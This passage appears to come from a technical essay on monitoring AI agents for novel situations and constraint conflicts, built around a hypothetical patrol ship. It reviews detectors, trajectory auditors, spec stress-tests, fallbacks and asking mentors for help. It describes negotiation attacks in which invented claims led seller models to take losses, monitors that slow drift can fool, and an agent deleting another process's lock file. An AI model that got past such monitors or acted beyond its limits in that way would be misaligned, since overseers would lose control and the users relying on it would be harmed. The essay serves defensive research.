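Such a check would miss most of the patrol ship's conflicts. Returning to base, rescuing a sailor and protecting a merchant are all approved uses, so a detector that tests whether each request is of an approved kind will accept all three, even when the ship can carry out only one.

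### When an alarm does not mean failure

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, propose OOD detection as the first of two monitoring layers. They argue that an alarm shows that an input is new but not necessarily that the system is failing, particularly for agents, which are meant to adapt to new circumstances. The first layer has a separate detector for each stream of data, such as text, images or sensor readings. An alarm from any detector starts the second layer, which is meant to show how the agent is handling the input. A human operator uses the output of both layers to decide whether to let the agent continue, interrupt it or switch it to a cautious fallback.

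In their example, an agent watches for leaks while a ship takes on liquid hydrogen as fuel. The detector raises an alarm because a pressure reading differs from anything in the training data. The operator reads the agent's written reasoning, sees that it has recognised a possible leak and begun a cautious response, and lets it continue.

The distinction between novelty and failure is sound, and Guérin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their image experiments. The second layer is less well supported. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may be plausible without reflecting what produced the answer, and that other ways of explaining a network often give inconsistent results. They recommend the framework only where decisions need not be made in real time, because the operator needs time to read and decide. They have not yet tested it in experiments.

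The order of the layers also makes constraint conflicts harder to detect, because the operator can see the agent's reasoning only after some input looks strange. Suppose an order to return arrives by radio while a camera shows a sailor in the water. If the ship's training included both kinds of input, neither detector raises an alarm, and the operator never sees the agent decide to turn for home. The framework monitors each stream separately, so it does not detect the conflict between them.

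Flehmig and colleagues also measure reliability by the rate at which the agent completes its tasks, so a ship that reaches port on time counts as reliable. They recognise that an agent may pursue its goal in a way that conflicts with human values, but they treat this as a matter of broader safety. The framework could still help with such conflicts if something other than unfamiliar input, such as a failed check of the agent's constraints, could start the second layer.

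### Successful and failed runs

Another approach is to monitor a task's whole trajectory as it develops. A trajectory is the record of every message, action and tool result in one run. In *Dream2Discern*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a second language model, the auditor, to read the trajectory so far and estimate how likely the run is to fail. The auditor updates its estimate after every step and raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds that step's threshold.

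The auditor learns from completed runs that someone has labelled as successes or failures, so unlike most OOD detectors it needs examples of failure. These take a lot of resources to collect because each requires a full run and a check of the result. Editing old runs to create more examples can make their labels wrong, because a small change can alter the outcome. When Zhang and colleagues changed an action or a tool's response in failed runs and let the agents continue, 85.7% of the runs they could verify succeeded.

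They therefore make the existing examples harder instead of collecting new ones. In each round, they look for a small change to the auditor's weights that makes its predictions worse, then train it to predict correctly despite the change. They remove the change before using the auditor. On one set of tests, a small auditor reached 90.3% accuracy with this method, up from 84.7% with the same training but no weight changes. On the other set, the same auditor did slightly worse with the method than without it.

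The first test set, StepShield, consists of agent runs annotated for safety monitoring, and its test incidents followed patterns that were absent from training. The second, AFTraj-2K, covers mathematics, programming and tool use. Auditors of two sizes, each trained three times, correctly classified an average of 91.0% and 91.5% of agent runs on AFTraj-2K, and 90.3% and 87.5% on StepShield. To catch 95% of failures, however, they would have raised false alarms in about a third of successful runs on AFTraj-2K and about half of the safe ones on StepShield.

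In one example, an agent had written a correct function for finding a median. A second agent, whose job was to test it, mistakenly replaced it with a function that found the maximum. The auditor raised an alarm at that step, two interactions before the test reported a failure. An auditor trained without the artificial difficulties raised its alarm only after the test had failed. Both alarms came after the mistake, but the earlier one left time to restore the function.

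Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, do without examples of failure. Their method, OAT, uses about 100 successful runs. It represents each step by the internal activity of a language model, and a small network learns how this activity normally develops from the start of a task to the end. The score for step t is the squared distance between the actual activity h_t and the activity ĥ_t that the network expects:

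e_t = ‖h_t − ĥ_t‖².

To explain a failure, OAT takes a run that is already known to have failed and identifies the steps that contributed. The researchers measured its success with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of flagged steps that were real errors with the share of real errors that OAT flagged.

| Method | F1 on tool-using tasks |
|---|---|
| OAT | 0.435 |
| Isolation forest on single steps | 0.411 |
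| GPT-4o, asked to find the errors | 0.212 |
| GPT-5, asked to find the errors | 0.181 |

OAT was far better than either language model, but only slightly better than an isolation forest that ignored the order of the steps. Most of its advantage over the language models therefore seems to come from comparing steps with successful runs rather than from modelling how a run develops. OAT's AUROC for separating erroneous steps from others was 0.629. On a second benchmark, in which several agents worked together, it was 0.758.

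OAT would need more work before it could serve as an alarm for a running agent. The method scales every run to the same length, which requires knowing where the run ended. Its threshold also allowed for alarms on about 20% of steps in successful runs, or about six false alarms in a 30-step run without mistakes. Speed would be less of an obstacle, since OAT took about a second per run, including extracting the model's internal activity.

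Both methods depend on what counts as success. If the *ClashBench* agent that deleted another process's lock file went on to finish its task, an outcome-only evaluation would count the run as a success, and a detector trained on such runs would learn to treat deleting locks as normal. Developers can avoid this by labelling a run as failed whenever the agent violated a constraint without good reason. But no detector makes that judgement for them, so they must judge the conflicts in the training runs themselves.

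### Gaps in written specifications

Developers also write model specifications, which describe how their language models should behave. These consist largely of principles in ordinary language, and two principles may conflict in a case the writers did not consider. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a way to search for such cases before users come across them.

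The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios, each of which forces a model to put one value ahead of another. They collected responses from twelve leading models and measured how much the responses differed. In scenarios with strong disagreement, models violated their specifications 5 to 13 times as often. The scenarios revealed three kinds of defect, which have counterparts on the patrol ship:

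| Defect in the specification | Naval counterpart |
|---|---|
| Principles contradict each other | One order requires radio silence and another an hourly report by radio |
| A principle has several interpretations | The duty of rescue may begin with the alert or when the ship sees the sailor |
| The principles are too coarse to separate better responses from worse ones | The orders require the ship to protect merchants but give no way to choose among four |

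The method resembles an ensemble test with twelve finished models. If a specification clearly settled a case, models that followed it would tend to give similar answers, so disagreement suggests that each model has filled a gap in its own way. Unlike most detectors, this method can find a doubtful case without anyone knowing the right answer.

The 5- to 13-fold difference compares two violation rates, so it doesn't show how common violations are. If models violated their specifications in 1% of the scenarios with little disagreement, the rate would be 5% to 13% in those with strong disagreement, and most of those would still involve no violation. Disagreement is a good way to decide which cases people should read first, but it doesn't establish that any one of them is a conflict.

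Disagreement between models can also have causes other than a gap in the specification. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* reports that model families differ systematically in which values they put first. Two developers may have trained their models to different but clear standards. As with any ensemble, a mistake that all twelve models share causes no disagreement, and models trained on much the same web text may well share some mistakes.

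The researchers recommend that developers clarify the passages behind the strongest disagreements and then repeat the test. They also suggest generating scenarios from other subjects and from safety principles. The patrol ship's developers could begin with rescue, piracy and fuel, and would probably find the clash between returning and rescuing within the first few hundred cases. They would be less likely to find a clash that depends on a particular memo, because a generated scenario would have to include that memo.

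### Strange arguments in a negotiation

An opponent can use arguments that an agent's developers never imagined. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues tested this at Microsoft Research with a simple market for coffee beans. The seller has ten beans and values each at $4. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. They have five turns to make offers, accept or walk away. Both gain at any price between $4 and $8.

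When the researchers asked language models to invent negotiating tactics, the models produced familiar ones, such as opening with an extreme price. The researchers then gave a model a Wikipedia article with each request and asked it to base a tactic on the article. They collected about 12 tactics from each of 2,500 articles, or about 30,000 in total. In a tactic based on an article about neural networks, the buyer claimed that a mathematical fault prevented its wallet from paying more than $3 per bean. Other buyers cited a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that capped the price at $2, or treated the beans as hostages and offered a ransom.

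A seller that believed the story about the wallet and sold all ten beans would end with $30, although it valued the beans at $40. The researchers counted any deal worse than walking away as a loss. With GPT-5 as the buyer, they found these loss rates:

| Seller | Negotiations in which the seller took a loss |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

When GPT-5 negotiated with itself 1,000 times without special tactics, neither side ever took a loss. If the true loss rate had been 0.5%, the chance of no losses in 1,000 negotiations would have been less than 1%, so the tactics very probably made a difference to GPT-5. Huang and colleagues give no such baseline for the other two sellers. Qwen3-4B is a small model and might have taken some of its losses even against an ordinary buyer. All three models date from 2025, and the experiment does not show how newer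 ones would do.

Huang and colleagues suggest that training explains this. During training, people judge which responses are safe, and people also invent the attacks used in testing, so models learn to resist arguments that might work on people. A story about a saturated wallet would fool hardly anyone, so it rarely appears in training or testing. The models therefore have no learned response to the story and go along with it because they are trained to be helpful.

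The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and their experiment doesn't separate it from other explanations. They report that models held firm against familiar tactics but give no loss rates for them. They also didn't score each tactic for unfamiliarity and check whether the less familiar ones worked better. Conversations with the special tactics repeated each other's wording about half as much as ordinary ones did, but that measures variety, not distance from the training data. Many of the tactics also contain false claims about laws or payment systems, which a seller might believe whether or not they are unusual.

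The loss rate also leaves out milder damage. A seller talked down from $7 to $4.10 has given up nearly all of its possible gain, but the experiment counts this as a normal deal. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* scores agents that negotiate purchases or arrange calendars for a user on both how much value they secure and how they go about the task.

A constraint check would have prevented every loss in the coffee market without recognising any strange arguments. The seller's software only has to compare the price with $4 before accepting. Even if the seller believes in the invented convention, it does not create a constraint conflict, because the seller can comply with a $2 price cap and avoid a loss by walking away. An agent that lists its options will find this one.

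If pirates send the patrol ship a forged order not to leave its position, and the agent adds the order to its constraints, the check will report a conflict with the duty to protect merchants. The conflict is false, but the table of options and violations doesn't show that. The agent has to ask whether the order really came from command, and odd wording is at least a reason to ask before obeying it.

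## Thresholds, false alarms and what the agent does next

Asking command about a suspicious order takes time, and every other response to an alarm has a cost too. An agent should abandon its policy only if it can expect to do better with its fallback, meaning whatever it does instead, such as stopping, asking or switching to a more cautious policy. If u is the detector's score, the agent should hand over to the fallback when

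E[loss from the policy | u] > E[loss from the fallback | u].

A simplified case turns this rule into a threshold. Let p be the probability, given the score, that the policy would fail. The policy costs nothing if it succeeds and M if it fails. The fallback costs F if the policy would have succeeded, because it interrupts useful work. It costs G if the policy would have failed, because it may not prevent all the harm. The agent should hand over when

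pM > (1 − p)F + pG, or p > F / (F + M − G).

Suppose a needless interruption carries a loss of 1 and a failure carries a loss of 100, which the fallback reduces to 20. The threshold for handing over is then a 1/81 probability of failure, or about 1.2%, so the agent should hand over even if the policy has a 98% chance of success. If the fallback does no better than the failing policy, G equals M and the threshold rises to 100%, so no alarm justifies handing over.

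Developers rarely know p, because they have few examples of failure. They usually choose a threshold that 99% of familiar inputs pass. This sets the false alarm rate on those inputs at 1%, but ignores M, F and G. Two ships with identical detectors may need different thresholds if only one can reach its commander within a minute.

### The cost of waiting

The sailor-overboard scenario shows how much harm a pause can do. A ship x miles from port with fuel for f miles can go as far as (f + x)/2 miles from port and still get home. When the alert comes, the ship is 20 miles out with fuel for 40, so it can go 30 miles from port. The sailor is between 25 and 35 miles from port, so the ship can reach about half of the possible positions.

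If the ship keeps sailing home while the agent deliberates, its reach shrinks quickly. After five miles, or 15 minutes at 20 knots, it is 15 miles out with fuel for 35. Its reach is now 25 miles, which rules out saving the sailor from almost all of the possible positions. Holding position is better, but it also shortens the reach. If an hour of holding burns as much fuel as two miles of travel, the reach falls to 29 miles, and the sailor has spent another hour in the water.

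Turning back at once keeps both options open. After five miles in the sailor's direction, the ship is 25 miles out with fuel for 35, so its reach is still 30 miles and it can still get home. The only loss is that it gets back later, which matters because the order to return is urgent.

In simulations by Jones and colleagues, the policies with the most conservative fuel safety margin rescued fewer sailors, no matter how much weight they gave to rescue.

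### Alarms that prevent harm

In a 2024 robot-arm study, Haider and colleagues tested whether alarms come early enough for a fallback to help. They knew of no earlier work on how OOD detection affects the safety of reinforcement-learning agents. They propose that developers define the operational design domain, then consider what kinds of unknown events could arise, and only then choose a detector, a threshold and a fallback.

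An event can be unknown to an agent because the environment changed after training, because the agent never explored that part of it, or because the agent failed to learn from what it saw. Developers could in principle find the last two problems in the training environment, so the study focuses on the first.

The strictest definition treats everything that did not occur in training as unknown. It supports strong guarantees but leaves no room for generalisation. The alternative is to measure similarity to the training experience, and the researchers describe seven ways to do so:

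| What the measure compares | Comment |
|---|---|
| Single states | Simple, but ignores the order of events |
| Trajectories | A nearby path counts as similar even if its shape is entirely different |
| The process that generates the states | A learned model can predict the next state and compare it with the real one |
| Context, such as friction | Separates changed conditions from the underlying process |
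| Meaning | No universal method exists |
| Expected future reward | The agent usually can't observe rewards after deployment |
| The task | Picking up boxes and throwing them produce different states in the same environment |

They built a detector on each of the first three. One measures the distance from the current state to recorded training states. Another uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, to predict several steps ahead. The third is PEDM, the group's earlier detector, which uses one-step predictions. They trained all three on 100 normal episodes, with thresholds that accepted 99% of familiar steps.

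The simulated arm has seven joints, and its policy observes 25 numbers that describe the gripper, the box and the target. In normal conditions it completes the task about 99% of the time. The researchers doubled the box's dimensions, made it 20 times as heavy, replaced it with a sphere, placed it near the edge of the table, or made it slide. They ran 100 episodes with each change and counted an episode as dangerous if the object fell from more than 10 cm.

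An alarm counted as successful only if it came while freezing the arm could still have prevented the drop. The table gives the results for PEDM:

| Change | Tasks completed | Dangerous episodes | Preventable by freezing | AUROC | Dangerous episodes caught in time | Other episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 14 | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Heavier box | 82 | 30 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
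| Sphere | 56 | 36 | 32 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
| Sliding box | 44 | 68 | 27 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

The usual measure, AUROC, was misleading here because it counted every step in an altered environment as one to detect, whether or not anything dangerous followed. The detectors' average scores were nearly equal, at 0.90 for state distance, 0.89 for the recurrent network and 0.90 for PEDM. But they caught only 52%, 55% and 65% of dangerous episodes in time, respectively, and they raised alarms in 81% to 85% of the altered episodes that had no dangerous drop. Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is sensitive but not specific, because it does not show whether an unfamiliar situation is a threat.

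No detector was best in every case. State distance caught 92% of the dangerous episodes when the box was near the edge, because an extreme position is visible in a single state. It caught only 10% when the box was heavier, because the extra weight can't be detected until the arm starts to lift it.

The sliding box also shows that a poor result may be due to the fallback rather than the detector. The study's percentages match counts out of all dangerous episodes, including those that freezing could not prevent. PEDM's 29% therefore represents 20 of 68 episodes. With freezing as the fallback, even a perfect detector could have prevented only 27 drops, seven more than PEDM. A fallback that set the box down gently might have prevented many more.

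Task success was also a poor guide to safety. With the heavier box, the arm completed 82 tasks and had 30 dangerous episodes, so at least 12 of its successes included a dangerous drop.

We can use the threshold rule to judge whether such a detector is worth using. With the heavier box, PEDM's alarms came in time for 13 dangerous episodes and interrupted 39 others, so freezing at each alarm is worthwhile if a dangerous drop is more than three times as bad as an interruption. With the box near the edge, the alarms came in time for nine dangerous episodes and interrupted 46 others, so a drop would have to be more than five times as bad.

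These ratios apply only to one task, one fallback and changes that the researchers chose. They also leave out false alarms in normal conditions, which matter more in a long deployment. With a threshold that 1% of familiar steps exceed, about 40% of normal 50-step episodes would contain at least one false alarm if the steps were independent.

### A month at sea

Suppose the patrol ship's detector checks the situation once a minute and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of ordinary minutes. In 30 days it makes 43,200 checks and raises about 43 false alarms. If one novel conflict occurs in that time and the detector has a 90% chance of catching it, the share of alarms that are real is

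0.9 / (0.9 + 43.2) ≈ 2%.

Cutting false alarms by 90% would raise the share of alarms that are real conflicts to 17%, while catching every conflict would raise it only to 2.3%.

Even so, the alarms may be worth obeying, because 2% is above the 1.2% threshold in the earlier example. With the same costs, ignoring every alarm costs 100 a month. Obeying every alarm costs about 71: 43 for the interruptions, 18 for the conflict when the detector catches it and 10 for the conflict when the detector misses it. But if each interruption cost 2 instead of 1, the total would be 114 and the agent would do better without the detector. Reducing the cost of a false alarm can therefore be as useful as improving the detector.

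One easy response is to run a second test. If the two tests erred independently and each had the rates above, they would raise a false alarm together only about once in two years, and 95% of joint alarms would be real. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because fog or a faulty sensor can mislead both tests. If the second test repeated just 20% of the first one's false alarms, only about 9% of joint alarms would be real.

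The constraint check is a good second test because it uses different information, but the agent should also run it when there is no statistical alarm.

False alarms also may not be spread evenly over the month, because consecutive minutes resemble each other. One unusual storm might cause all 43 in an afternoon. The agent could group these into a single interruption. Without grouping, an officer who supervises 50 such ships would receive an average of 72 alarms a day.

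### Adding up small deviations

A detector can reduce false alarms by waiting for evidence to accumulate. Aljaafari and colleagues trace this idea to Wald's sequential test, which compares how probable the data so far are under two hypotheses. The test continues until the ratio of the two probabilities crosses an upper or a lower boundary. Page applied it to detecting changes, and the result is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM:

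S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) > h.

Here x(t) is the latest score, standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in familiar conditions. The allowance k makes the sum tend downwards when nothing is wrong, and the maximum stops it from falling below zero. Without that limit, the sum could become very negative during a long quiet period, and later evidence would first have to bring it back up to zero.

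Suppose k = 0.5 and the scores are 1.2, 0.3, 1.5 and 0.9. S starts at zero and becomes 0.7, 0.5, 1.5 and then 1.9, so it rises overall even though no single score is remarkable.

The best k depends on the change that developers want to detect. If the scores follow a bell curve whose mean rises from 0 to μ, the logarithm of Wald's ratio grows at each step by μ(x − μ/2). The natural choice is therefore k = μ/2. A standard approximation then gives these averages for a rise of one standard deviation, with k = 0.5, one check a minute and independent scores:

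| Alarm level h | False alarms in 30 days | Delay after the change (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 8 |
| 5 | 46 | 10 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 20 |

Doubling h from 5 to 10 roughly doubles the delay but cuts false alarms by a factor of about 150. A detector that checks each score separately is much slower to detect small changes. With a 0.1% false-alarm rate, it raises about as many false alarms as the test with h = 5 but takes about 55 minutes to detect the same rise. It is slightly faster when the change is large, because a single extreme score triggers it.

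Scores from a real ship are not independent, because heavy seas can raise fuel consumption for hours. The sum then grows without any lasting change, so false alarms are more frequent than in the table. Developers can set h by replaying long recordings of normal voyages instead of using the formula.

CUSUM suits causes that build up, such as growth on the hull or pirates who gradually change their routes. It works poorly for a conflict that arrives in a single message, such as an order to return while a sailor is in the water, because no series of small deviations precedes it.

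### When the baseline moves

Many detectors update their idea of what is normal, so that the changing seasons don't cause endless alarms. A common method is a running average,

m(t) = (1 − λ)m(t−1) + λx(t),

where λ is the weight of the newest observation. The detector raises an alarm when x(t) is too far from m(t−1).

This baseline can follow a slow change so closely that the alarm never sounds. If x rises by d each day, the gap between the observation and the baseline settles at d/λ. Suppose fuel consumption rises by 0.1 standard deviations a day and λ is 0.1. Apart from random variation, the gap levels off at one standard deviation, below the alarm threshold of three. After 100 days, consumption is ten standard deviations above its original level, which may be enough to make a rescue impossible. A fixed baseline would have triggered the alarm after about 30 days.

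An opponent could exploit the same weakness. Pirates who came a little closer to the shipping lane each week might cause the detector to classify their presence as normal before they attacked.

Developers can use the moving baseline to detect sudden changes and add a fixed one to measure total drift. They can also stop updating the moving baseline while a CUSUM score is high, or update it only with data from periods that someone has reviewed. A fixed baseline will eventually trigger alarms for harmless changes too, but reviewing slow drift once a month is much less disruptive than interrupting a mission.

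The review of conflicts has to cover the agent's choices as well as its measurements, so that badly handled voyages don't become part of the baseline.

### Choosing a fallback

No single fallback suits every alarm:

| Fallback | When it works | How it can fail for the patrol ship |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Nothing gets worse during the pause | The sailor remains in the water |
| Cautious policy | Some action keeps the important options open | Caution about fuel prevents a rescue |
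| Returning to familiar states | The agent can leave the problem behind | Port is familiar, so the ship abandons the sailor |
| Gathering information | A new fact could change the choice in time | The search uses up the fuel needed for the rescue |
| Asking a person | A competent answer arrives before the options close | The radio is down or the reply is late |

Stopping is attractive because it is simple to build and test. It works for a robot arm that has not yet lifted a box, but not for a ship whose duties all require it to move. Haider and colleagues note that some applications will need a more sophisticated response. For example, a car may slow down in an unknown situation, but it must never crash.

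Returning to familiar states helps only if the agent can leave the cause of the alarm behind. A ship can back out of an uncharted shallow, but if an order caused the alarm, the order still applies wherever the ship goes. If the unfamiliar conditions are likely to return, the agent can instead keep a specialised policy for them. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) trains such local experts for a simulated walker whose dynamics change repeatedly.

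Information is valuable only if it could change the decision. Learning that the sailor is 14 miles behind would prevent a hopeless search, but learning the sailor's rank would not affect the choice. Jones and colleagues assume in their simulations that the relevant knowledge is already available, so they do not measure the time or resources needed to obtain it. They acknowledge that how an agent searches for knowledge is critical to both the quality and the timing of its decisions.

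The right fallback also depends on whether the agent is surprised or torn. An agent is surprised when a model that has predicted well turns out wrong, as when a rudder jams, or when two such models make conflicting predictions. It is torn when its models predict the same outcome for a plan, but one part of the plan looks very good and another very bad, as with the sailor and the order to return. This can happen even if everything goes as predicted. More observations can resolve surprise, but they may not show which duty should come first. To decide that, the agent probably needs a person or a further norm.

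Software can look for this inner conflict by valuing the parts of a plan separately. Suppose obeying the order is worth +8 and disobeying it −8, while saving the sailor is worth +10 and abandoning him −10. Going home then scores +8 and −10, and attempting the rescue scores +10 and −8. An agent that only averages these values gets −1 for going home and +1 for the rescue, so it chooses the rescue without detecting the conflict. An agent that records the spread finds a gap of 18 in both plans and can raise an alarm.

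A more conservative design rejects any plan with a strongly negative part. Here it would reject both plans, so the agent would need an acceptable default. Doing nothing is the obvious candidate, but it disobeys the order and abandons the sailor. When constraints truly conflict, every option violates at least one, so a rule that rejects all violations always ends in the default, however bad that is. The alarm threshold is also hard to set, because nearly every useful plan has some drawback.

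### A pessimistic agent

Some designs make deferring to a person part of the agent's ordinary decisions instead of a response to a separate detector. michaelcohen (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describes one that he developed with Marcus Hutter. The agent has a human mentor and can act or defer at every step:

1. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of how the world works, and to many models of what the mentor would do.
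2. It takes the most probable world models until their combined probability reaches β, a number between 0 and 1.
3. It values each of its possible policies by the worst result that any of these models predicts, and picks the policy with the best worst case.
4. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do.
5. It defers if the mentor's value exceeds its own worst-case value plus some random positive noise. It also defers if its own worst-case value is zero.

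Suppose two world models have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. Plan A would earn 0.9 under the first and 0.2 under the second, and plan B would earn 0.5 and 0.4. With β = 0.5, the agent considers only the first model and picks plan A, expecting to earn 0.9. With β = 0.8, it considers both models and picks plan B, because its worst case is 0.4 and plan A's is 0.2. If the mentor would earn 0.7, the agent then defers as long as the noise is below 0.3. In a new situation the models tend to disagree more, so the worst case is lower and the agent defers more readily.

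If the true environment is among its models, the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. For any event below a chosen level of computational complexity, developers can also choose the models and β so that the agent, with high probability, is never the first to cause it. To do this, they need an upper limit on the bad event's complexity but not a formal definition of the event.

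This is a strong guarantee, but it protects a precedent only until the mentor breaks it. If a mentor once left a sailor behind for good reasons, the theorem no longer prevents the agent from doing so for bad ones. michaelcohen also concedes that the agent would take far too much computation to build, and that practical approximations might lose the safety guarantees. He is unsure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust.

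### How much help is enough?

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyses theoretically how often an agent must consult a mentor to stay safe. It scores each step by the probability of avoiding an irreparable error, then multiplies these probabilities because one such error ruins everything. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

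They first show that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor could avoid one with certainty. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a world without catastrophes, an algorithm can bring both the rate of asking and the extra risk, compared with the mentor, down towards zero.

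The proof relies on an assumption called local generalisation. If the mentor would take action π(x) in situation x and π(x′) in situation x′, then using the second action in the first situation reduces the probability of safety by at most L‖x − x′‖. Advice from a similar situation is therefore nearly as safe as fresh advice, and L limits how quickly safety falls as the situations become less alike.

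This assumption is harder to satisfy when constraints conflict. Suppose advice to go back is right for a sailor 9.9 miles behind and disastrous at 10.1 miles. If the description contains only distances, L must be very large. Adding a feature for whether the ship can reach both the sailor and port would put the two cases far apart, so L could be smaller. Plaut and colleagues require only that some suitable description exists, and the algorithm doesn't need to know which one.

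Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward. In their example, an agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to permanent high reward and the other to permanent low reward. The agent cannot work out which is which alone, but a mentor can tell it. Their algorithm lets the agent approach the mentor's performance while asking less and less often, even if errors are irreversible and no exact state ever recurs.

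However, the guarantee takes effect slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the average loss per step shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)) after T steps. Halving it takes 64 times as many steps when n is 2, and more than four million times as many when n is 10. The theory shows that safe learning with a mentor is possible, which was not obvious, but it gives little assurance about the first few novel conflicts a ship meets.

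### Help that comes too late

In these theories the mentor answers before the agent acts, but experiments suggest that agents often fail to ask in time. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agent learned to run right rather than to fetch the coin. They then moved the coin to random places and let the agent ask an expert program for the next action.

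They first tried five measures of uncertainty in the agent's choice of action. All of them improved its results, but the agent seldom asked for help when it reached the misplaced coin. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had already jumped over or run past the coin. Asking at random moments, with the same number of requests, worked significantly better and did about as well as a detector of unusual observations.

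The researchers suspect that random requests did well because some of them came early. To see what was possible, they trained two helpers in the altered levels, which real developers could not do. Both did far better than the other methods. The helper that saw the screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The helper that used the agent's internal features asked less often with the coin present than without it. The agent had apparently not learned to represent the coin internally, because running right was enough to earn the reward during training.

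A ship could have the same problem. If its policy never needed to distinguish a person in the water from floating debris, a detector that reads only the policy's internal features may not pick up the difference. Observations from outside the policy, or an explicit rule about people in the water, would avoid this.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, ran a much larger test, comparing 23 methods in 19 environments that included mazes, video games and robot manipulation. The agent could hand control to an expert and take it back, but it was penalised for using this help and had no contact with the expert during training. To choose settings in advance, they had a deliberately undertrained agent stand in for the novice and the fully trained agent stand in for the expert.

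No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. Simple measures of the policy's confidence significantly beat an OOD detector in ten environments. Choosing better among the candidate methods would have changed little in most environments, but replacing them with strategies trained under the real test conditions brought large improvements in ten, so the existing methods seem too simple for the task.

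Asking for help at random is unlikely to work as well on patrol. In the altered CoinRun levels, every episode differs from training, so almost any early request is useful. A ship that asked at random in 1% of minutes would make 432 requests a month but would have only a 26% chance of asking during a particular 30-minute attack. The success of random asking is better evidence that current detectors trigger requests at the wrong time than that timing doesn't matter.

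The experts in both studies are programs that respond immediately, and Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that real costs may vary with time and context. A person needs time to read the situation and reply. Help is in time only if

detection delay + reply time + time to act ≤ time until the option disappears.

If a pirate attack lasts 30 minutes, and detection and a reply take ten minutes each, a responding ship has at most ten minutes to get there. At 30 knots, it can cover five nautical miles in that time, compared with 15 if it had left when the attack began.

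The agent can gain time by asking before the conflict is certain, for instance when two merchant ships first come within range of suspicious boats. While it waits, it can take the action that keeps the most options open, as when the ship turns back towards the sailor. It also needs a deadline and a default action if nobody answers. Developers should agree on that action with the commander before the voyage, because waiting past the deadline is in effect a decision that nobody approved.
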